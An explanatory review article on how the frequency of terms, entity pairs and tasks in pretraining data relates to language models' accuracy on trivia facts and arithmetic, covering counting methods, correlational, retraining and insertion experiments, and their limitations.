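# Pretraining term frequency and how well language models learn facts and skills

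## What it means for something to be frequent in training data

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns from a very large body of text, called a corpus, in which some things appear far more often than others. Pretraining frequency is the number of times something, such as a name, a pair of names, a fact or a kind of task, appears in the corpus. Since the early 2020s, researchers have repeatedly found that models answer more accurately about frequent things than about rare ones. It is much less settled whether the same holds for moral norms, or for an AI assistant's tendency to avoid doing harm.

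### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes passages of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of passages, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. Nobody marks which facts in the text are true or important, but a fact that appears in many passages causes many small adjustments.

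A model that has only been through this stage is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example conversations, comparisons of better and worse replies, and rewards for good results.

The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text and 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, all before post-training. Developers call the specialised phase midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of midtraining as a phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training, and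 often includes code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this phase. A base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, which makes it harder to attribute a behaviour to a single stage.

To test what a base model knows, researchers mostly use few-shot prompting, which means placing some solved examples in the prompt before the real question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave their models four questions with answers and a fifth without one. The examples show the model how to format its answer, but they don't change its parameters or provide background text on the fifth question, so the answer has to come from pretraining.

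### The long tail

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word in a text appears about 1/n times as often as the most common word. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" is the most common word and appears 69,971 times. "Of" is second with 36,411, slightly more than half as many. "And" is third with 28,852, whereas an exact 1/n rule would give about 23,300.

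The frequency of names is just as uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the same institute as Olmo 3. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Luxembourg is a well-documented European state, and minor poets, small companies and distant stars come up far less often. The long tail is the very large number of entities and facts that each appear rarely. A bigger corpus of the same kind does not remove it, because mentions of common things increase along with mentions of rare ones.

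### What there is to count

Kandpal and colleagues use the poet Dante's birthplace, Florence, as an example of a fact that a model might learn. Its frequency can be measured in several ways. One can count a single term, either "Dante" or "Florence", or count co-occurrence, the appearance of both terms in the same document, sequence or short window of text. One can also count passages that state the fact, or examples of a kind of task, here quiz items that ask for anyone's birthplace. The made-up sentences below show how much these counts differ.

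| Sentence in the corpus | "Dante" | "Florence" | Both together | States the fact | Birthplace quiz item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante wrote the Divine Comedy. | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Florence banished Dante in 1302. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dante was born in Florence. | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The author of the Divine Comedy was a Florentine by birth. | no | no | no | yes | no |
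| Birthplace of Petrarch: Arezzo. | no | no | no | no | yes |

The best measure of how often training data states a fact, such as Dante's birthplace, would be the number of passages that state it. That number is very hard to get, because a program would have to understand every passage. Most studies of facts therefore use co-occurrence, which is how often the two related things, here Dante and Florence, appear together. They rely on earlier work which found that when two related things appear together, the text often states the relation too.

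Counting the documents that mention a pair of entities is only a rough proxy for counting those that state the fact connecting them. Kandpal and colleagues call a document relevant if it contains both the main entity of the question and the entity that answers it. They drew 300 trivia questions and read one relevant document for each. A third of the documents held enough information to answer the question, and another 27% held some of it. One example question is which New York building by William Van Alen was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document that names him as architect of the Chrysler Building but leaves out the height record would contain only some of the information needed.

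Counting documents that mention only one of the entities predicts accuracy less well than counting documents that mention both. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was unrelated to the count for either the question's entity or the answer's entity alone. This makes sense for a question about where Dante came from, because travel writing often mentions Florence, but a page about the city's hotels doesn't teach a model that Dante came from there.

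Task frequency, or how often the training data contains examples of a task, is separate from how often it contains a particular fact. A model could become practised at answering birthplace questions by training on thousands of them, even if none of its data mentioned Dante. Its data could also include hundreds of biographies that describe Dante's birth but few questions in quiz form. Ordinary text search is a poor way to count a task because no fixed string marks it.

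### How researchers count

The simplest method is string search. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools that count the documents containing a given word or phrase, and analyzed ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a faster engine based on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All the occurrences of "born in Florence" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program only has to find the first and last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

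String search cannot distinguish the city of Florence from Florence Nightingale, but entity linking sometimes can. An entity linker is a program that matches each mention to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person. Kandpal and colleagues ran one over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They dropped every question whose two entities never appeared in the same document, judging that the linker had probably made a mistake. Their results therefore cover only facts with at least one relevant document.

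A third method counts terms within the training batches. Models are trained on sequences of fixed length, so a long document gets cut into several. If a history of Italy mentions Dante in one sequence and Florence only in another, a count over whole documents registers a co-occurrence that never appeared within one sequence. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted by batch, searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in about a day on 900 processors. Whole-document counts were only slightly too high. The main advantage of counting by batch is that it gives the total at any point in training, so researchers can compare a partly trained model with the data used to train it so far.

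Each of these methods needs the training text, and few developers publish it. Many release a model's parameters, which lets anybody run the model but doesn't show how often Dante appeared in its corpus. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3 along with its parameters, which is why research in this area often uses Olmo models. Large companies are rarely this open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers and found that training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria and the list of companies had also changed.

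For closed models, researchers have to guess term frequencies from a public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a much smaller collection of web pages, and put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty. Such guesses have some support, because what is rare in one large English corpus tends to be rare in others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora, the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97.

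### Repetition in other words

Even when the whole corpus is available, the results of an exact search depend on the wording of the query. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web text and got 838 hits for "olympics gold medalist" but 95,816 for "olympic gold medalist". Their program reduces this problem by also accepting similar words, extra words and missing words, but it compares word by word and cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Chan and colleagues handled that case by adding the counts for all of a country's names. Both methods would be unlikely to find the sentence about the Florentine author of the Divine Comedy.

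Translations are harder to count, because whether they act as repetition seems to depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, translated 1,000 English documents into Chinese, French and German, and calculated the direction in which each version would shift a model's parameters during training. The shifts from a document and its translation were clearly more alike than those from two unrelated English documents in more capable models, but often no more alike in weaker ones. If an Italian biography of Dante has partly the same effect on a strong model as an English one, English counts understate how much relevant text that model has learned from, and the error grows as models improve. The evidence for this is indirect. When Kazdan and colleagues trained models from scratch, they used exact copies instead of translations, because the models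 they could train were too small for translations to act as repeats.

Duplicates can also make counts overstate how much distinct text a corpus has on a subject. Elazar and colleagues calculated that about half the documents in RedPajama, a large public corpus, are exact duplicates. If a thousand websites copy one encyclopaedia entry on Dante, the document count rises by a thousand but the corpus gains no new wording.

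### Three kinds of evidence

Correlation is the most common kind of evidence, and the weakest. Researchers sort questions by frequency and check whether accuracy rises with the count. But rare items may be harder for other reasons. Questions about obscure people might be longer or more ambiguous, or might ask for finer detail.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at how well people answered the same questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. This counts against the idea that the rare questions were badly worded or confusing. It is weaker evidence about how hard the facts are to know, since the people had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them.

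Differences in question difficulty can explain much of an apparent effect of training data. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored test questions with eight models that differed only in which year's web pages they were trained on, and measured how much the probability of each question and its answer varied between years. Six other models did better on the questions with high variation, by 7.3 points on average. This gap fell to 3.7 points after adjusting for how improbable the text was overall under the yearly models, and to 1.4 after a fuller adjustment for difficulty. Variation between years differs from frequency, but a raw correlation with frequency could shrink in the same way.

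Retraining gives better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web corpus, then picked trivia questions at every level of frequency, deleted all their relevant documents and trained a second model on what was left. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain a difference in their accuracy. Accuracy dropped most on the questions that had lost the most documents. The method is blunt, though, because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, including everything else in those documents. It also tests only the removal of all relevant documents, so it doesn't show what happens when their number falls by half.

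The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set the frequency themselves. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and added passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some ten times in different words, and some once. Because the facts were invented, they could not have appeared in the earlier training data, so the researchers knew the exact number of exposures. An exposure is one occasion on which a model trains on a passage that states a given fact.

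Controlled insertion also lets researchers separate the effect of how many times a fact appears from the effect of its share of the corpus. *Hubble* (2025) compares models trained with and without inserted text on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Ten mentions of Dante's birthplace make up five times as large a share of the smaller corpus as of the larger one, and only an experiment that varies corpus size can show whether that matters. These experiments are less realistic than ordinary pretraining because inserted passages lack the variety of contexts in which a real fact appears, and because the models are small by current standards. Chang and colleagues used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest *Hubble* models have 8 billion.

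Two questions recur in research on pretraining frequency. The first is how much a model's accuracy depends on how often the relevant material appeared in its training data, after controlling for difficulty, and whether that dependence weakens as models improve. The second is whether norms behave like facts, so that a model learns a norm better if thousands of documents discuss it than if it appears in only a few. Norms raise a complication that a fact like Dante's birthplace does not, because a model may have learned well what people regard as harmful and still help someone do it.

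## Arithmetic with common and uncommon numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration that language models multiplied more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. In one example, GPT-J-6B was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, the less common number. The rules of multiplication are the same for every number, so there is no obvious reason for a model that has learned them and can apply them reliably to do better on common numbers.

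### The 2022 experiment

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J-6B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that built all three, had also published their training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile. With the corpus available, the researchers could count how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in it. They also counted how often terms appeared within five words of each other. For the problem 23 × 18 = 414, they could count 23 alone, 23 near 18, or 23 near the answer, 414.

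Two of the eleven tasks were ordinary addition and multiplication. Two more replaced the operation with a symbol, as in "What is 23 # 18?", so the model had to work out from solved examples whether # meant plus or times. The other seven converted units of time, such as minutes to seconds or decades to years.

In the first four tasks, the first operand was below 100 and among the 200 most frequent numbers in the corpus. The second operand ranged from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 problems per task. For the time conversions, the researchers chose numbers that often appear near the unit's name. Most of these tasks had 100 problems. The researchers put 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt and averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

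To summarise the results, they defined the performance gap, which is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

Δ = Acc(most frequent 10%) − Acc(least frequent 10%)

The invented table below has ten first operands, so each tenth contains a single number.

| First operand | Appearances in the corpus (millions) | Accuracy over all second operands |
|---|---|---|
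| 10 | 95 | 90% |
| 12 | 60 | 72% |
| 20 | 55 | 84% |
| 24 | 40 | 55% |
| 30 | 38 | 70% |
| 48 | 15 | 30% |
| 37 | 9 | 22% |
| 67 | 7 | 15% |
| 83 | 5 | 12% |
| 79 | 4 | 14% |

Accuracy is 90% for the most frequent operand, 10, and 14% for the least frequent, 79, so the gap is 90 − 14 = 76 points. The eight numbers in between do not affect the gap. The real experiment had about a hundred first operands, so each tenth contained about ten numbers.

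GPT-J's gaps on the four arithmetic tasks were large.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication written as # | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
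| Multiplication written as # | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition written as # | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition written as # | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right for the most common operands and at most 22.4% for the least common. Extra examples barely reduced this gap. They raised accuracy in the tasks with the # symbol but also widened the gap, so accuracy improved mostly for common numbers.

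A gap can also be small because the model gets almost every problem wrong. Without solved examples, GPT-J answered about 1% of the problems correctly in six of the seven time conversions, and its gap by number and unit was zero in all six.

Converting decades to years was the only task GPT-J could do on which the gap disappeared. With two examples, the model got 76.5% right and the gap was 38.8 points. With four, accuracy rose to 96.7% and the gap fell to 2.9 points, and with eight they were 99.6% and zero. If every error at 96.7% accuracy had involved the rarest tenth of the numbers, the gap would have been about 33 points, so the remaining errors were not concentrated there. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model can generalise on this task because the rule is simply to write a zero after the number. They also allow that they may have counted the wrong terms and missed an effect.

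Other conversions needed real multiplication, and their accuracy gaps between common and uncommon numbers persisted. With sixteen examples, GPT-J converted months to weeks with 84.5% accuracy, but the gap was still 43.4 points.

### Does a gap show that a model isn't reasoning?

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should be about as accurate with 23 as with 24, so a large gap in accuracy casts doubt on whether it is reasoning. The main difficulty with this argument is that common numbers, such as small and round ones, are often easier to calculate with. For example, the most frequent operand in the invented table is 10, which is also easy to multiply by.

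Two recent studies show that the digits themselves affect accuracy in multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits in a problem multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. By this measure, 20 × 30 scores 8 and 27 × 36 scores 16, although both involve two-digit numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, compared problems that need different amounts of carrying. For example, 40 × 22 needs no carrying and 99 × 55 needs it in three columns. Accuracy fell as carrying increased, except among the longest problems, which included too few without carrying for a useful comparison.

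The comparison of 24 with 23 largely avoids this problem. Both numbers have two non-zero digits, and one would expect multiplying by 24 to be harder because it requires slightly more carrying. But this is only one pair, chosen as an illustration, and a proper test would compare many numbers of similar difficulty but different frequency.

The 89.9-point gap is weaker evidence for an effect of frequency than the 77.6-point gap, despite being larger. The smaller gap comes from ranking problems by first operand. Razeghi and colleagues combined every first operand with the same fifty second operands, so the second operand could not cause the difference. The larger gap comes from ranking by first operand and answer, which lets the second operands differ between groups. Small answers tend to be common numbers, and they come from small multipliers, so the most frequent tenth probably contains many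 easy problems such as 12 × 2.

People who can multiply still tend to be slower and make more mistakes when the operands are larger, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) describes a simulation that reproduced this effect after learning multiplication tables in which small numbers came up more often than large ones. If practice explains even part of the effect in people, a model that can multiply may also have a frequency gap, so requiring a gap of exactly zero is too strict. But GPT-J's gap is far larger than one would expect from a competent adult with a pencil and paper, which suggests that the model had no procedure that worked reliably for two-digit numbers in general.

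Even the least frequent numbers in this experiment appeared in the Pile millions of times, so GPT-J had plenty of text from which to learn what 23 is, but it may have had far fewer chances to learn that 23 times 18 is 414. OpenAI's researchers had earlier searched GPT-3's training data for exact addition phrases and found few, which they took as a sign that the model had not memorised the answers. Razeghi and colleagues reply that such a search is not enough, because the frequency of a single operand already predicts accuracy.

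The researchers make no causal claim and say that other factors may explain some of the correlation. They add that equal accuracy on common and uncommon numbers would probably not be enough to establish reasoning, though it may be necessary. They recommend changing the training data to test for causation, as the retraining and insertion experiments on facts later did.

### How the gap grows during training

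In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the addition and multiplication tests on the Pythia models, a family built for studying the course of training. The models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile in the same order. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints, or partly trained copies, of each model. They tested the versions trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. For every checkpoint, they counted only the text the model had processed by then, which removed an uncertainty in the earlier study, where the models differed in more than size.

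The table gives the multiplication gap by first operand, in points, with four solved examples in the prompt.

| Training steps completed | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

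The small models had small gaps in accuracy between common and uncommon numbers because they were bad at arithmetic with any number. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did poorly even late in training and with sixteen examples in the prompt. The larger models improved more on common numbers than on uncommon ones.

Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, when a correlation between frequency and accuracy appears in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in the multiplication results. The 12-billion-parameter model already had a 29-point gap at 39,000 steps, and the gap widened at every checkpoint they reported.

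These results show more clearly when the gap appears, but not whether frequency causes it. The count for every number rises during training, so a number that is common at one checkpoint is almost certainly still common at the next. If common numbers are also easier, a model would probably learn them first even if frequency had no effect. The results do suggest how the gap should change as a model improves. It is small when the model fails at everything, grows as the model masters the common numbers, and has to shrink again if the model masters the rest. Pythia's largest models had not reached that last stage.

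### Where newer models have removed the effect

Newer base models can add short numbers with few or no errors. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave several of them 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers that needed no carrying, with one solved example in each prompt. Llama 3 8B answered all of them correctly, and OLMo 2 7B got 99% right. Perfect accuracy leaves no gap between common and uncommon numbers, however their frequency is counted, and 99% accuracy allows a gap of at most about 10 points. Number frequency therefore no longer has much effect on such sums, even in base models of modest size.

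Their experiments on the models' internals suggest a reason. The researchers found partly separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. A model given 347 + 231 should answer 578. When they replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity recorded during 261 + 512, which equals 773, only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units neurons changed the answer in this way in 51% of additions, so the separation is incomplete. A model that adds column by column mainly needs to know how to add the ten digits, which are all extremely common, so it should matter little whether the number 347 is rare.

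Multiplication remains difficult for small models that have to answer immediately. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues reported results for five such models on 16,991 problems, with no tools and no space to write out working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. Gemma 4 E2B got 28.8% right overall and 40% on multiplications of two two-digit numbers. Operand frequency could explain some of these errors, but the study measured carrying and did not count how often each operand appears in training text.

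Models' mistakes provide more direct evidence of the effect of frequency. In many kinds of data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in the corpus used to train OLMo 2. They then wrote arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral-7B still produced small digits too often, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an answer.

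One test by Shao and colleagues also makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the bias toward small digits. Before doubling the last number in a list, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify it, and it did this more accurately when the digit it had to produce was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. Copying an 8 takes no more calculation than copying a 1. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training data caused the bias, because they did not change the data. The bias also seems to explain only a small share of errors. When they switched off the neurons that most favoured the digit 1, the models produced fewer 1s, but accuracy on the four harder tasks they tested changed by less than 1.5 points.

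Leading models that write out their working no longer show the effect on the two-digit problems from the 2022 experiment. The best evidence comes from much harder problems. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports tests with long numbers, most of which would seldom appear in any corpus. At the maximum reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions and 97.8% of multiplications right. A model could not reach those scores by doing well only on familiar numbers. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 got only 76.6% of additions and 14.2% of multiplications right, so the improvement depended on the extra reasoning. Very long numbers are still a problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models got more than half of multiplications right with operands of up to eight digits, but every model failed at fifteen digits.

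Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, helps explain why models now write out their working by default. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplication problems, only some of which included the intermediate steps. When 10% or 25% of the problems included them, the models' most probable answers were almost never correct. During subsequent reinforcement learning, the models began to write longer answers, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. They had already learned to write out the steps from a minority of examples, and the rewards made them do so routinely.

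Models can also write code to do the arithmetic. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Its creators had found that models did worse on the altered problems and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. The new study retested 20 older open models and found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which predicted more errors in four of those eight models. When the models wrote a short program and a computer ran it, number size no longer had a significant effect. The models could set up the problems with large numbers but had failed at the arithmetic. The study cannot establish whether large numbers caused trouble because they have more digits or because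 they are rarer, but running the calculation as code removes both difficulties.

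## Trivia questions and the number of documents that answer them

Trivia questions test the effect of frequency on memory more directly than arithmetic does. A language model can work out 23 × 18, or write code that does, but it can only know where Dante was born if it learned that from text. In the best-known test, Kandpal and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on each question with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

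### From a question to a count

Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which contains queries people typed into Google. Their entity linker had already listed the documents that mention each entity, so they only had to choose two entities per question and compare those entities' lists.

The accepted answers to the question about Dante's birthplace are Florence, City of Florence and Italy. The linker matches "Florence" and "City of Florence" to the same entity, and the program uses this as the answer entity because it is the most common one among the answers. The program then picks the entity in the question that shares the most documents with the answer entity, which here is Dante. If Dante appears in documents 4, 17 and 52, and Florence in 17, 30 and 52, the question has two relevant documents, 17 and 52.

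This method tends to overcount. For a question about which poet from Florence put his own teacher in hell, the program would count every document that mentions both Florence and Dante, though few of them mention the teacher. In the hand check of 300 questions, about 60% of the sampled documents contained at least some of the information needed.

If about 60% of the documents are useful at every level of frequency, this error inflates every count by the same factor and leaves the questions in the same order. It would harm the results only if the useful share differed between common and rare pairs, and 300 documents is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

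### How accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of models with public training data. The GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J, ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BigScience's BLOOM family ranges from 560 million to 176 billion. BLOOM's training data was multilingual, but the researchers counted only the English documents. They marked an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents, using powers of ten as boundaries, such as 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000.

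The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is an average gain of about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, going from 10 documents to 20 helps about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The pattern was the same on Natural Questions, but accuracy was lower.

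Repetition also helped large models more than small ones. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

Accuracy also correlated with the number of documents containing a single one of the two entities, regardless of whether the other appeared, except among questions whose entities rarely appeared in the same document. This is probably because common entities appear alongside many others. Florence, for example, appears in many documents, so it also tends to share documents with any given artist, and its own count is a rough substitute for the joint count. When the joint count is low, the single count no longer works as a substitute.

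### Are rare questions simply harder?

People could consult the relevant Wikipedia text, and they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about obscure topics more often ask for a simple fact, and that the answers are easier to find because Wikipedia's pages on those topics are shorter.

Like humans given the right passage, GPT-Neo models with that passage in the prompt became less accurate as the number of relevant documents rose. Questions about rare facts were therefore easier than average when the model could read the answer, so confusing wording cannot explain why models did worse than average on them from memory. Some rare answers might still be harder to memorise for another reason, such as containing an unusual name that the model has to produce as many tokens.

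The retraining experiment addresses that possibility by keeping the questions the same. Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group before training the second model. Its accuracy was almost the same as the first model's on questions that originally had few relevant documents, but much lower on those that originally had many.

This pattern is weak evidence of how much each additional document contributes. The original model answered few of the rare questions correctly, so its accuracy on them could not fall far. The loss would have grown with frequency even if ten documents had been enough for the model to learn any fact.

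Because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, the second model also trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) add that removing so many documents changes the frequency of other terms and the mix of subjects in the corpus.

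Nadkarni and colleagues ran a narrower experiment that avoids much of this problem. They took partly trained OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found facts that each model first answered correctly after a particular short stretch of training and still got right later. They then repeated that stretch with different documents. When they replaced every document that mentioned both entities in one of these facts (0.5% to 4.7% of the text), accuracy on those facts fell. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed, so the swap had not simply made the model worse overall.

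Even so, accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. It fell to that level only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17% to 44% of the text. Co-occurrence in recent text therefore helps a model learn a fact but doesn't account for all the learning. The model may have learned part of the fact before the stretch began, or inferred it from documents that each mention only one of the entities. When Nadkarni and colleagues instead moved documents with both entities into an earlier stretch, the models learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

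Many exam questions have no obvious pair of entities. For these, the researchers used a search program that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer. They then replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. On science questions that the smaller model had just learned, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. Relevant text therefore affects more than facts that link two names, although these results come from early in training and may not fully carry over to a finished model.

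### Questions about obscure people and places

Most TriviaQA questions are about well-documented facts. The two entities in a typical question appear together in 100 to 100,000 documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) wanted more obscure facts, so they built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with a fixed template for each of 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

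They used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for frequency instead of counting documents. Page views are easy to look up and are available even when a model's training data is secret. Across ten models, accuracy rose with page views for almost all types of question. The correlation was about 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003, the best model they tested, and only about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

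Questions about countries were an exception. No model did better on popular subjects, and accuracy was high throughout, because names often indicate the country. A model that has never encountered a particular Italian village can guess from the spelling of its name that it is in Italy.

Size made little difference on the 4,000 least popular questions. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 15% right, a model with 20 billion got 16%, and the much larger davinci-003 got 19%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. The comparison slightly understates davinci-003's ability, because its prompt had no solved examples, to save money, while the other models' prompts had fifteen. Lucky guesses probably account for part of each score, so the models may have known fewer of the answers than they got right.

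Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains from size even on rare questions. Mallen and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because the older datasets mostly concern popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues also counted any question with fewer than 100 relevant documents as rare, and a larger model may be able to learn a fact that appears in 80 documents but not one that appears in three.

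*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models, measuring popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. The effect of popularity varied by model. Llama 4 Scout recalled only 6% to 8% of the expected facts at every level of popularity. Like the small models that failed at all arithmetic, it showed no gap because it did poorly on common items as well as rare ones.

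### How well page views match the training text

Page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what the training text contains. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They counted mentions of each in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 models, including alternative names that a language model judged unambiguous. The table gives rank correlations with those counts, averaged over the five types, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns come from asking the models which entity is more popular in every pair within a type.

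| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Judgments of the 7-billion-parameter model | Judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 200 most frequent of each type | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 200 least frequent of each type | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The overall figure of 0.76 overstates how useful page views are. Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 entities of each type but kept only the 200 most and 200 least frequent. A measure that separated those two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would score about 0.75. Page views evidently separate famous people from obscure ones, but they are almost no use for ranking obscure people by how often the training text mentions them.

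*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a less direct check on more models. For 22 of them, the researchers compared an entity's page views with the probability the model gave to its name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85.

The main PopQA result still holds despite these findings, because the 4,000 least popular subjects are almost certainly rarer as a group than the rest. But the findings make a flat line within that group weak evidence that frequency has stopped mattering. If page views order the subjects almost at random, accuracy will look unrelated to page views even if it depends heavily on the real counts.

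### Would bigger models solve the problem?

Kandpal and colleagues considered three remedies for rare facts: more data, bigger models and retrieval. They expected little from more data. Based on the average slope for the largest BLOOM model, five times as many relevant documents would raise accuracy by about 7 points. Drawing on different sources would not help much either, because facts that are rare in one of the large corpora they compared are usually rare in the others.

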